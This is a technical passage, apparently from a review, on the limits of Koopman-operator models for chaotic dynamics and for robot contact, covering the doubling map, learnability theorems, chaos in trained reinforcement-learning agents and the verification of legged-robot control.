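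Giving the model the intended action as an extra input cut its error from 1.31 to 1.09 times that of an ordinary network with the same input. The gap varied between tasks. The error ratio was 1.55 on another humanoid and 1.12 on a running robot called HalfCheetah, and there was no gap on Hopper. Only one of the repairs that Ge and colleagues tried during training came close to the ordinary network's accuracy. It feeds the action into the nonlinear encoder, so the action no longer enters the model linearly or bilinearly.

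## What goes wrong when the dynamics are chaotic?

A system is chaotic if it stays in a bounded region while small differences between starting states grow exponentially. The rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz equations it is about 0.906, according to *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025), so a small gap grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time. The inverse of the exponent is the Lyapunov time, which is the average time a gap takes to grow by a factor of e, or 2.72, according to *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026). For the Lorenz equations it is 1.1 time units.

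Even a perfect model can forecast a chaotic system only for a limited time, because nobody knows the starting state exactly. An initial error of 0.001 grows to 0.5 in ln 500, or about 6.2, Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Finite Koopman models have a further problem, which we can work out exactly for one simple chaotic system.

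### The doubling map

Let x be a position on a circle, measured as a fraction of a full turn. Each step doubles it and drops the whole number:

x' = 2x mod 1.

The doubling map sends x to 2x mod 1. Each step doubles any small gap between two states, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. Starting points of 0.3 and 0.3001 are 0.41 apart after 12 steps, measured around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point. Each step also deletes the first binary digit of x, so someone who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting point knows nothing about x after ten steps.

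Take as observables the waves

eₖ(x) = cos(2πkx) + i sin(2πkx),

where the frequency k is a whole number. Doubling x doubles the frequency, so Keₖ = e₂ₖ. Now cut the dictionary off at frequency 64, which leaves 129 observables from −64 to 64. Frequency 1 becomes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 over six steps, and the model reproduces all of this exactly. On the seventh step it becomes 128, which is outside the dictionary. With evenly spread data, e₁₂₈ is orthogonal to every observable in the dictionary, so least squares replaces it with zero.

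Every frequency except 0 leaves the dictionary within seven steps. The seventh power of the fitted matrix therefore sends every dictionary function except the constant to zero, so the matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the constant and all its other eigenvalues are 0. Its forecast of cos(2πx) is exact for six steps and zero after that.

Doubling the frequency cutoff lets the model predict one more step. A modeller who knows the map can use far fewer observables by keeping only frequencies that are powers of two. Then 21 observables, with frequencies from 1 to 2²⁰, are enough to predict 20 steps. But the highest-frequency observable goes through about a million cycles around the circle, so the starting point must be known to much better than a millionth of a turn.

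### A spectrum without eigenvalues

The true operator has no eigenfunctions except constants. Suppose a nonzero g is a combination of e₁, e₂, e₄ and so on, and Kg = λg. Nothing maps to e₁, so Kg contains no e₁, and if λ is not zero then g contains none either. Then Kg contains no e₂, so neither does g, and repeating this for each later frequency shows that g is zero, a contradiction. If λ is zero, Kg must be zero, which is impossible for a nonzero g because K preserves the average size of every observable. The same argument works for every other chain, such as 3, 6, 12 and so on.

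An operator like this has a continuous spectrum. Eigenfunctions can be followed separately, like the few pure tones of a bell, but a continuous spectrum is like the hiss of a waterfall, spread over a range of frequencies with no single tone to follow. Mezić and colleagues describe spaces in which an observable splits into a part from the eigenvalues and a part from the continuous spectrum. A finite matrix can approximate the continuous part only for a limited time.

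For the doubling map, the spectrum fills the entire unit disc. For λ on the disc's edge, some combinations of waves are nearly eigenfunctions, but only if they include very high frequencies. With frequencies up to 64, the best relative residual is 0.39. Reducing it to 0.1 requires frequencies up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

Inside the disc there are no such combinations, because K preserves size and so the relative residual is at least 1 − |λ|. These values of λ are in the spectrum because K − λ has no inverse. For λ = 0, for example, no observable g satisfies Kg = e₁. The fitted matrix has e₆₄ as an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0, but K maps e₆₄ to e₁₂₈, which is just as large. The relative residual is therefore 1, and residual DMD rejects this eigenfunction.

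A system can have a continuous spectrum without being chaotic. One example has two angles, x and y, where x stays fixed and y increases by x at every step. Its only eigenvalue is 1, but gaps between nearby states grow only in proportion to time. Chaotic systems can also have eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues measured how much of an observable belongs to the eigenfunction part of the spectrum and how much to the continuous part. They applied K many times and averaged how much of the observable remained within a finite dictionary. The eigenfunction part keeps returning to the dictionary, while the continuous part leaves it, as frequency 1 does above.

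They applied this to the kinetic energy of a simulated fluid in a box with a moving lid, at increasing Reynolds numbers (a measure of how strongly inertia dominates viscosity). The flow is steady up to a Reynolds number of 10,000, then periodic, and from about 15,000 it oscillates at several frequencies. Around 18,000, a few percent of the energy signal belongs to the continuous spectrum, and from 22,000 all of it does.

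### What the truncated model still gets right

The cut-off model of the doubling map predicts long-run averages correctly for almost every start. From these starts, every wave except the constant averages zero, which is the model's forecast from step 7 onwards. One exception is the trajectory 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, which repeats forever and gives cos(2πx) an average of −0.25. A random draw has probability zero of picking an exceptional start, but a guarantee for every state has to include them.

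The eigenvalue 0 is also correct in a statistical sense. The correlation between cos(2πx) now and at any later step is exactly zero, so the loop forgets this observable at once. Slipantschuk, Bandtlow and Just (2019), in *Dynamic mode decomposition for analytic maps*, show that 1 and 0 are the true decay rates of correlations for very smooth observables. They also study bent versions of the doubling map. One of these, for an angle φ, is

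φ' = 2φ + 2 arctan(0.5 sin φ / (1 − 0.5 cos φ)).

Here EDMD finds the eigenvalues 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. The autocorrelation of cos φ + i sin φ after n steps is (−0.5)ⁿ times its value at n = 0, matching the second eigenvalue.

These rates describe averages over many starting points. No observable decays at these rates along individual trajectories, so a residual test would reject the corresponding eigenvalues. In *EDMD for expanding circle maps and their complex perturbations* (Bandtlow, Just and Slipantschuk, 2023), they are eigenvalues of K acting on a larger space that includes objects too irregular to be ordinary functions. The paper proves that EDMD converges to them exponentially fast for smooth circle maps that stretch everywhere, given enough evenly spaced samples. For the doubling map with frequencies up to 64, 260 samples are enough.

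A safety claim may concern averages or individual trajectories. Suppose the unsafe region is the arc from 0.50 to 0.51. Almost every trajectory spends one percent of its time there. A model of averages can establish this, which may be enough to estimate wear or a failure rate, but it can't determine whether a particular run will enter the arc in the next 50 steps. Even an exact reachable set would not help much, because a starting arc 0.001 wide covers the whole circle after ten steps.

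### Spectra that no algorithm can learn

More data and a better algorithm might seem to be the answer. Colbrook and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of systems they are not enough. They imagine an algorithm that can sample as many transitions as it likes, as precisely as it likes, and keeps updating its answer. No algorithm's answers converge to the truth for every system in any of these classes:

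| Class of systems | What the algorithm should learn |
|---|---|
| Continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps of a disc | The spectrum |
| Smooth, invertible maps of an interval with bounded slopes | Every λ that has approximate eigenfunctions |
| Smooth, invertible, area-preserving maps of two angles with slopes of at most 2 | Whether there is any eigenvalue other than 1 |

Even a randomised algorithm cannot guarantee convergence with a probability above 50 percent for every system in the class. This is a worst-case limit, so an algorithm may still succeed on most systems that people care about.

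The proofs construct a system on which a given algorithm fails. In the construction that is easiest to follow, the state is two angles, x and y, and at each step x stays fixed while y turns by f(x). If f increases steadily, y turns at a different speed for each x, and the only eigenvalue is 1. But if f equals a constant c on some interval, however short, then all the states in that strip turn by the same amount, and the observable equal to cos y + i sin y on the strip and 0 elsewhere is an eigenfunction.

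The adversary starts with a steadily increasing f and waits until the algorithm answers "no other eigenvalue". By then the algorithm has seen only finitely many samples of finite precision, so the adversary can add a flat piece where there are no samples. It waits for the answer to change, then tilts the flat piece by less than the measurement precision and waits again. Repeating this on ever smaller intervals produces a single limiting system on which the algorithm's answers never settle.

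For the disc, the adversary switches between two maps. One is a half-turn, whose spectrum contains only 1 and −1. The other is a twist that turns each circle about the centre by a different angle, and its spectrum is the whole unit circle. For any finite set of samples from the twist, some smooth-looking distortion of the half-turn matches them to within the measurement precision. None of these disc maps is chaotic. The theorem reflects how little we can learn about a spectrum from finite data, a problem that is not limited to chaotic systems.

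The spectrum can be learned in one limit under two assumptions: the system preserves area, or some other measure of volume, and the modeller knows how quickly F can vary, for example from a bound on its slope. A single algorithm then converges for every such system and gives error bounds. With only one of the assumptions, the modeller needs two successive limits, such as unlimited data for a fixed dictionary and then an ever larger dictionary, and no rule fixed in advance can determine how much data each dictionary needs. With neither assumption, three limits are necessary. Even with both, no algorithm can decide in one limit whether there are eigenvalues other than 1.

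A trained agent's loop usually violates the first assumption while the agent approaches its goal, but the motion it settles into often satisfies the assumption. Given only a slope limit, an algorithm can still find approximate eigenfunctions for any fixed tolerance and verify their residuals. The theorems also don't rule out finite-horizon safety checks, because those checks need a bound on the one-step error but don't need the spectrum.

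### How far ahead can current models forecast?

The usual test is the Lorenz system, whose trajectories circle one of two lobes and switch between them irregularly. *Deep-Koopman-KANDy* (2026) trained a neural encoder with linear latent dynamics. Over 12 validation trajectories, the model's forecast error stayed below half the normal spread of the data for an average of 0.97 Lyapunov times (standard deviation 0.47), and below the full spread for 1.37. All the learned eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, so a long forecast fades to a constant, as it does for the doubling map.

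*SPIKE* (2026) reports a much longer horizon of about 12 Lyapunov times, compared with less than 0.1 for the same kind of network without a Koopman penalty. These networks are physics-informed: their training also penalises violations of the known Lorenz equations, so the figure doesn't show what a model fitted only to transitions can do. For any method, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, grows to 0.5 after about 36 Lyapunov times.

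Measure-preserving EDMD builds known structure into the model by forcing the fitted matrix to keep the average size of observables constant, which puts every eigenvalue on the unit circle. In the classification by Colbrook and colleagues, the eigenvalues still need not converge to the spectrum, but the estimate of how an observable's energy is spread over frequencies does converge. The constraint helps with statistics more than with forecasts. In the doubling map, such a matrix has to send e₆₄ to something else in the dictionary, so after step 6 the forecast keeps its full size but is unrelated to the real value. Its typical error is then √2 times the size of the observable, whereas ordinary EDMD, which predicts zero, has an error equal to that size.

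*KoopGen* (2026) uses networks designed for continuous spectra and reports predicting the Lorenz system better over long horizons than existing methods. It also presents three learned eigenfunctions, one with a phase that advances smoothly as the trajectory switches lobes. These can only be approximate, because the Koopman operator for the Lorenz system on its attractor has no eigenvalue except 1. Computing their residuals would show how long each remains useful.

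In any model whose dictionary is not invariant, the lifted state can stop matching a real state during a forecast. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) corrects this by repeatedly resetting the predicted coordinates. Without the reset, its forecast of the Lorenz system would approach an average over the attractor. The reset keeps the forecast looking like a Lorenz trajectory, but the forecast soon separates from the real one, after which, according to the paper, a pointwise comparison means little.

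Controllers can often rely on predictions over horizons shorter than the Lyapunov time. *Koopman operator learning for predictive control via Khatri-Rao kernel regression* (2026) adds an input to the Lorenz system and fits its model on windows of 20 steps, or 0.2 time units, which is less than a fifth of a Lyapunov time. Some slow quantities also remain predictable in a chaotic system. The weather that moves Arctic sea ice is chaotic, but Colbrook and colleagues forecast the ice with at most 510 observables, after discarding modes with large residuals. Beyond one month ahead, their forecasts classified ice and open water more accurately than those of IceNet, a neural network with 44 million weights.

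### Are trained agents chaotic?

Redman's analysis of agents during training assumed that the operator has only eigenvalues, because an agent that performs well should not be chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested that expectation on seven simulated control tasks. They trained agents with SAC, DreamerV3 and TD3, another standard algorithm, using three random seeds for each. They then displaced the state by 0.0001 in every direction and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small, and averaged the results over 20 starting states.

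SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, which were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. Nearby trajectories therefore converge on these tasks, as Redman's assumption requires. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. The exponent was zero in every environment when no actions were taken, so the policies caused the chaos.

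DreamerV3 was chaotic on all seven tasks. The table gives its total reward, out of a possible 1,000, and its exponent. The fourth column shows how many steps a small error would take to grow a hundredfold at that rate.

| Task | Reward | Exponent | Steps to grow 100-fold | Exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 141 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 | 0.025 | 185 | 0.023 |
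| Cart-pole, swing-up | 781 | 0.015 | 309 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 0.169 | 27 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 0.161 | 29 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 0.135 | 34 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 0.034 | 137 | 0.028 |

The fourth column assumes that the exponents are per step, which fits another of their results. When they changed the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, the trajectories under a SAC policy clearly separated after about 50 steps.

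High reward and chaos can therefore occur together. An agent can keep a walker upright almost perfectly while the exact timing of its movements is unpredictable. DreamerV3 draws part of its internal state at random, so some of its measured divergence could be noise if the two runs used different draws, but that would not explain the results for SAC and TD3 on the walker and the cheetah. Young and Pugeault did not test PPO, A2C, or Redman's Acrobot and LunarLander tasks, so Redman's agents may still not be chaotic. But good performance is not evidence that an agent isn't chaotic, and a researcher who needs to assume this should measure the exponent.

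The chaos sometimes affects performance too. On the walker and cheetah tasks, tiny changes to the starting state made the sequences of rewards diverge, and a walking agent with a good average reward scored very badly on some runs. Young and Pugeault also cite a result by Wang, Herbert and Gao about changes to the policy. The expected total reward is guaranteed to change at a bounded rate with the policy's parameters only if the exponent is below −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, and every DreamerV3 exponent in the table is above it. In such a loop, even a small retraining update can greatly change the outcome.

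To make the loops more stable, Young and Pugeault used DreamerV3's world model to generate three futures from the same state, and penalised the policy when they differed. The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on one (last column of the table), but only the point mass became non-chaotic. Rewards stayed similar. With noise added to the observations, the new agents outperformed ordinary DreamerV3 on four of six tasks and roughly matched it on the other two.

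For the standing walker without the penalty, a set of starting states 0.001 wide would stretch to a width of about 1 in 41 steps. Reachable sets for that policy would soon be too large to be of much use in a proof, however accurate the Koopman model. A tracking controller such as the one in ScaRe-Kro changes the loop and may remove the chaos. If the policy can't be changed, one could instead prove safety over hundreds of steps by finding a region that contains no unsafe states and that the loop never leaves. Trajectories can diverge inside such a region without making the loop unsafe.

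## What goes wrong when there is contact?

An impact can separate two nearly identical states in a single step, whereas in a chaotic loop they take many steps to separate. Legged robots hit the ground several times a second, and robot hands keep making and breaking contact with objects, so this problem arises constantly for policies trained for these machines.

### Why the sampled map jumps

Suppose a ball hits a rigid floor at 3 m/s and rebounds at 2.4 m/s. We record its state, which is its height and velocity, every 0.01 seconds. If the ball is 2.95 cm above the floor and falling at 2.90 m/s, it reaches the floor exactly at the next recording. If it starts a hundredth of a millimetre higher, it is still falling at 3 m/s at the next recording, but if it starts lower by the same amount, it has already bounced and is rising at 2.4 m/s. The two velocities differ by 5.4 m/s, and moving the two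 starting heights closer together does not reduce the difference.

A Koopman model with continuous observables and a continuous read-out predicts a velocity that varies continuously with the start. Let p be its prediction for a start on the boundary. Just above and just below the boundary, the prediction is still almost p, but the true velocities are −3 and 2.4 m/s. The two errors, |p + 3| and |2.4 − p|, add up to at least 5.4, so one of them is at least 2.7. No such model can guarantee an error below 2.7 m/s near the boundary, however many observables it has and whether they are polynomials, cosines or neural encoders.

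A larger dictionary can only narrow the band of starting states where the error is large, which reduces the average error but not the worst-case error. In the accumulation formula, the one-step bound e is at least 2.7 for any region that contains the boundary.

The real trajectories are close again one step later, when both balls are rising at about 2.3 m/s. The model's error may persist. The value of p with the smallest worst-case error is −0.3 m/s, which describes a ball that hits the floor very slowly. If the model decodes this state and lifts that state again, even an accurate prediction of the next bounce takes the ball up only 3 mm, whereas the real ball rises 29 cm.

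### Does the operator exist at all?

Some researchers conclude from such jumps that Koopman theory does not apply. O'Neill, Terrones and Asada (2025), in *Koopman global linearization of contact dynamics for robot locomotion and manipulation*, say that a Koopman operator is not guaranteed to exist for a system with discontinuities. O'Neill and Asada (2024), in *Koopman Dynamic Modeling for Global and Unified Representations of Rigid Body Systems*, trace the problem to a requirement that g(F(x)) belong to a Hilbert space of observables, such as the functions with a finite mean square. They argue that hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps or switches, may not meet this requirement.

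Others hold that the operator exists but is hard to approximate. Shi and colleagues say that an infinite basis of observables can represent any nonlinear system, including discontinuous ones, but warn that a practical dictionary may have to be extremely large. *An operator-theoretic viewpoint to non-smooth dynamical systems* (2016) had already applied Koopman analysis to a pendulum whose state resets when it reaches certain angles.

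The definition of the Koopman operator, (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)), suggests that the operator exists even when F is discontinuous, since the formula makes sense for any F. If g is bounded, so is Kg, and a bounded function with a few jumps has a finite mean square on a bounded region. Asada (2022), in *Global, Unified Representation of Heterogenous Robot Dynamics Using Composition Operators*, checks this for a map with a jump and finds that it holds for every basis function with a finite index. He treats this as a weaker condition that justifies only truncated models. But every function in his basis has a finite index, so his existence theorem appears to need no further condition.

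Impacts can cause a different problem in a mean-square space, where two observables count as equal if they differ only on a set of zero volume. In the simplest walker, a standard model of two-legged walking, the state after a foot strike does not depend on how fast the swinging leg was moving before it. States that fill a four-dimensional region therefore land on a three-dimensional surface, which has zero volume. Changing g only on that surface gives an observable that counts as equal to g but can change Kg throughout the region, so the Koopman operator K is not well defined on this space. Any map that destroys information in this way causes the same problem, even if it is smooth. The operator is still well defined on the space of all bounded functions.

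### An exact linear model of a system that jumps

A finite model can even be exact with suitable observables. *Koopman Operators for Global Analysis of Hybrid Limit-Cycling Systems* (Katayama and Susuki, 2024) requires each observable to have the same value just before and just after a reset, which in effect treats the two states as the same point. *Transfer Operators for Stochastic Hybrid Systems on Manifolds with Guard-Induced Resets* (2026) uses the same condition for systems with randomness.

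In their example, x1 decays at rate 1 and x2 at rate 2. When x1 reaches 1, the state jumps to x1 = 2 and x2 increases by 1. From the eigenfunctions that Katayama and Susuki give, we can build the lifted state

z = (cos θ, sin θ, x2 − x1²/3), with θ = 2π ln x1 / ln 2.

The angle θ is 2π at x1 = 2 and 0 at x1 = 1, so its cosine and sine do not change at the reset. The third entry of z is x2 − 1/3 before the reset and (x2 + 1) − 4/3 after it, so it does not change either. Between resets, θ changes at a constant rate and the third entry decays at rate 2. A single 3 × 3 matrix therefore advances z by a fixed time step without error, however many resets occur during the step.

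This is consistent with the argument about the ball, because the discontinuity has moved from the dynamics to the read-out. Where θ passes zero, x1 has to jump from 1 to 2, so a tiny error in the angle can cause an error of 1 in x1. A verifier would have to split any reachable set that crosses this point.

The general theorem also has strict conditions. Every trajectory must reach the next reset and converge to a single cycle, so a walker that sometimes falls doesn't qualify. Resets must be one-to-one, which excludes the simplest walker. The bouncing ball doesn't qualify either, because its bounces keep getting shorter and infinitely many fit into about 2.4 seconds.

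### Making the contact soft

O'Neill and colleagues avoid the jump in velocity by using a viscoelastic contact model, in which the bodies overlap slightly and a spring and damper push them apart. They argue that this is also more realistic, since a real impact changes velocity very quickly but not instantly.

The next velocity then changes continuously with the start, but steeply, by an amount that depends on the stiffness the modeller chooses. The table gives rough values for the ball, ignoring gravity and the effect of damping on the depth. The last column shows how close every start must be to a recorded one to keep a slope-based error bound from growing by more than 0.1 m/s between samples. This assumes that the error is as steep as the real map.

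| Duration of contact | Depth the ball sinks | Change in next velocity per mm of height | Distance to nearest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rigid) | 0 | A jump of 5.4 m/s | No distance is small enough |
| 1 ms | 1 mm | 1.8 m/s | 0.06 mm |
| 10 ms | 1 cm | 0.18 m/s | 0.6 mm |

Softening makes the map easier to fit by moving the error into the physical model. If the real floor is concrete, a proof about a ball that sinks 1 cm guarantees little about the real ball without a separate bound on the difference. O'Neill and colleagues report that predictions get worse when the stiffness rises above a certain level, while very soft contact makes the force slow to control. They suggest choosing hardware to suit the model, for example by covering a robot's feet with viscoelastic material, which would make the soft model more accurate.

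Even when a contact is soft, a fitted model can blur the moment it begins. O'Neill and Asada simulated a peg falling onto the sloping rim of a hole. Their best model combined 200 learned observables with 50 radial basis functions. A clustering algorithm placed most of these functions near the contact surface. The model predicted the bounce and was more accurate on average than similarly sized models with only one kind of observable. But in the trajectory they show, the predicted path begins to leave the true one before the peg touches the rim, as if the contact force had started early.

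### Control-Coherent Koopman models

Soft contact also helps with the action. O'Neill and colleagues split the state into the actuator's variables p, such as motor positions and speeds, and the remaining variables q. They require the action to enter only the actuator's equation, and to enter it linearly:

p' = f₁(p, q) + Bₚu,
q' = f₂(p, q).

A rigid contact would break this structure. When a rigid leg stands on a rigid floor, the leg's length determines the body's height, so p and q are no longer independent. A spring between foot and floor lets them vary separately.

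A Control-Coherent Koopman model puts p itself into the lifted state, z = (p, g), where g contains the other observables. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the matrix A for the system with no action.
2. Add Bₚu to the rows for p. The actuator's equations supply Bₚ, so the regression does not have to separate the effect of the action from that of the state.
3. Correct the rows for g, which also depend on p. The correction is A₂₁A₁₁⁻¹Bₚu, where A₁₁ is the block of A that maps p to the next p and A₂₁ is the block that maps p to the next g.

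The result has the form z' = Az + Bu with a constant B. O'Neill and colleagues derive step 3 using a first-order approximation for short time steps, although they describe the treatment of the action as involving no approximation. This treatment cannot be exact for an observable such as p², whose next value contains a product of p and u.

The method was tested on a simulated rimless wheel, a hub with six spokes that motors can lengthen and shorten. The wheel switches between zero, one and two spokes on the floor, and a single linear model with radial basis functions covers all three cases. A controller used this model to plan 0.2 seconds ahead. One plan correctly predicted a change from one spoke on the floor to two and back again. Over ten 20-second trials, the wheel travelled more than 15 m on average. Controllers based on local linearisation or DMD with control could not keep it rolling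 consistently. Without step 3, the average was still above 15 m, but the controller used slightly more control effort.

They also controlled a real robot finger that pushed blocks across a table. When the finger started on the wrong side of a round block, the controller moved it around the block and then pushed towards the goal. With a square block, the controller either pushed steadily or shoved the block and let it slide, depending on how the designers weighted speed against effort. In simulation, planning took 5.2 milliseconds on average. A bilinear model also predicted accurately, but planning with it took more than ten times as long.

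These results don't bound the prediction error, because replanning can compensate for a poor model. In another simulation, the friction was much lower than in the model and the block kept overshooting, but the controller still followed the target reasonably well.

### Calculating the matrix from the equations

Asada's direct encoding removes the dependence on recorded data. It replaces the sums in EDMD by integrals over the whole region:

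A = QR⁻¹, where Qᵢⱼ = ∫ gᵢ(F(x)) gⱼ(x) dx and Rᵢⱼ = ∫ gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x) dx.

This is the matrix that EDMD would approach with unlimited, evenly spread data. It has no estimation error, and it gives brief contacts their proper weight by volume. It still has projection error, and the argument about jumps still applies.

Asada tested it on a map of the interval from 0 to 1 made of two straight lines with a jump between them. With 17 or 33 sines and cosines as observables, the prediction errors were large, but with 1,025 the forecast followed the jumping trajectory almost perfectly. Asada says the error goes to zero "in the mean". The largest error does not go to zero, because a truncated series of sines and cosines still passes through the middle of the jump.

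Using a thousand observables for one state variable scales poorly to robots, since covering six variables equally finely with products of these functions would take about 10¹⁸. Asada suggests concentrating radial basis functions near the discontinuity, but also notes that the integrals become hard to compute beyond six or seven variables. His second example, a weight hanging from two cables that can go slack, has four variables and used 1,500 radial basis functions. The model followed the weight through many bounces, but the cables could stretch slightly, so the velocity never jumped. Direct encoding therefore reduces the average error, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with the number of variables.

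### Using the rhythm of a gait

In a regular gait, each foot lands at the same point of every cycle, so the recent past shows when the next impact is due. *Koopman Operator Based Time-Delay Embeddings and State History Augmented LQR* (Yang and Bhounsule, 2025) uses this regularity to model periodic systems with impacts. Its lifted state is a history of states and actions covering about one cycle or more.

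One test used a pendulum that bounces between two angles with a period of 1.144 seconds. With 110 delays of 0.01 seconds, the typical error was 0.008 radians in the angle and 0.015 radians per second in the angular velocity, which changes by about 2.5 radians per second at each bounce. For the simplest walker, with 300 delays, the errors in the angles and angular velocities were at most 0.003.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yang and Bhounsule compared the predictions with the same periodic trajectory they had used for fitting. A rule that repeats the previous period reproduces any periodic signal, including its jumps, without representing contact.

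The method works by restricting the states it covers. Yang and Bhounsule say that the order and timing of the contacts must stay the same, even under disturbances, and that the model is valid only near the gait it was fitted to. They therefore limit the control method to robots with a motor for every degree of freedom, which have enough control authority to maintain that timing. If a foot lands early on a stone, the history still indicates an impact at the usual time. Before using the model, a safety check would have to prove that the timing cannot change, which is a large part of what the check was supposed to establish.

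### One model for each contact phase

If we know which feet are on the ground, we can fit a separate model for each combination, so none has to approximate a jump. *Learning Koopman Representations for Hybrid Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2020) gave each mode its own matrix but used the same dictionary for all modes, so the lifted state keeps its meaning when the mode changes. On a small test system, this was easier to train and more accurate than two alternatives that encoded the mode in continuous variables. With all three methods, decoding the state and lifting it again at every step gave better long-term predictions than repeated matrix multiplication alone.

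*Koopman Operator Based Linear Model Predictive Control for 2D Quadruped Trotting, Bounding* (Yang and Bhounsule, 2025) applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot. It fitted separate models for different sets of feet on the ground and switched between them on a timetable. When bounding, for example, the front feet are on the ground for 0.1 seconds and the rear feet for 0.05 seconds, with a flight phase of 0.1 seconds in between. Over 0.05 seconds within one phase, the models' errors were within 0.0001, measured against simplified equations for a single rigid body rather than the full simulated robot.

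The robot then met blocks 5 to 7 cm high in its path. It slipped twice and pitched forward sharply while trotting. While bounding, it caught a front foot on a block and lost much of its speed. It recovered each time, helped by a controller that replanned 200 times a second. No one could have predicted these events from the small fitting errors. In the fitted models, the force from the ground is an input that the controller sets, but a slipping foot does not produce that force.

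Separate models reduce the error within each phase, but the rule for switching between them must also be right. For a safety check, that rule has to depend on the state instead of a schedule, and the verifier has to split every reachable set that crosses a contact boundary. Four feet that can each be on or off the ground give 16 combinations. If every piece splits in two at each of ten steps, the verifier has 1,024 pieces to track.

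### Why good walking data can hide a fall

Suppose a model's velocity error is 0.01 m/s on 99.9 percent of the recorded transitions and 2.7 m/s on the rest. The large errors all occur at contact, where a mistake can determine whether the robot stays upright, yet the average absolute error is only 0.013 m/s.

Least squares makes this imbalance worse. O'Neill and Asada point out that contacts are usually brief and so make up only a small part of the data, while the fit favours regions with many samples. Weighting the data to compensate for sample density should help, but the models they obtained this way were unstable. Data from a competent walking policy contain many ordinary footfalls, few slips and perhaps no falls. Held-out data from the same policy have the same gaps, so the test error can be low even if the model predicts slips and falls poorly.

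Slips and trips can also have more lasting effects than a change in the timing of a bounce. The two balls were moving almost identically again one step later. But if one robot's swinging foot just clears the edge of a block and another's, a millimetre lower, catches on it, the first robot may keep walking while the second falls. Walking and lying on the ground are then separate long-run outcomes, which a continuous exact model generally cannot distinguish.

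The recorded state x may even omit the cause of the failure. Whether a foot slips depends on the friction under it, and whether it trips depends on the height of the ground. If x doesn't include these, the same x can lead to a normal step or to a slip, so the next state is not a function of the current one. On a uniform floor the omission is harmless and can't be detected from the data, but a model fitted to that data will predict a normal step on a wet patch even when the foot slips.

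Calibration on new runs, as in the conformal tests on Hopper, accounts for the impacts in those runs but can miss a slip that happens once in a thousand runs. A modeller with a simulator can search for such cases by starting runs close to contact boundaries, varying the friction and adding unexpected obstacles, and can then report the largest errors separately from the average. The search can still miss a range of starting positions that leads to large errors if that range is only a fraction of a millimetre wide.
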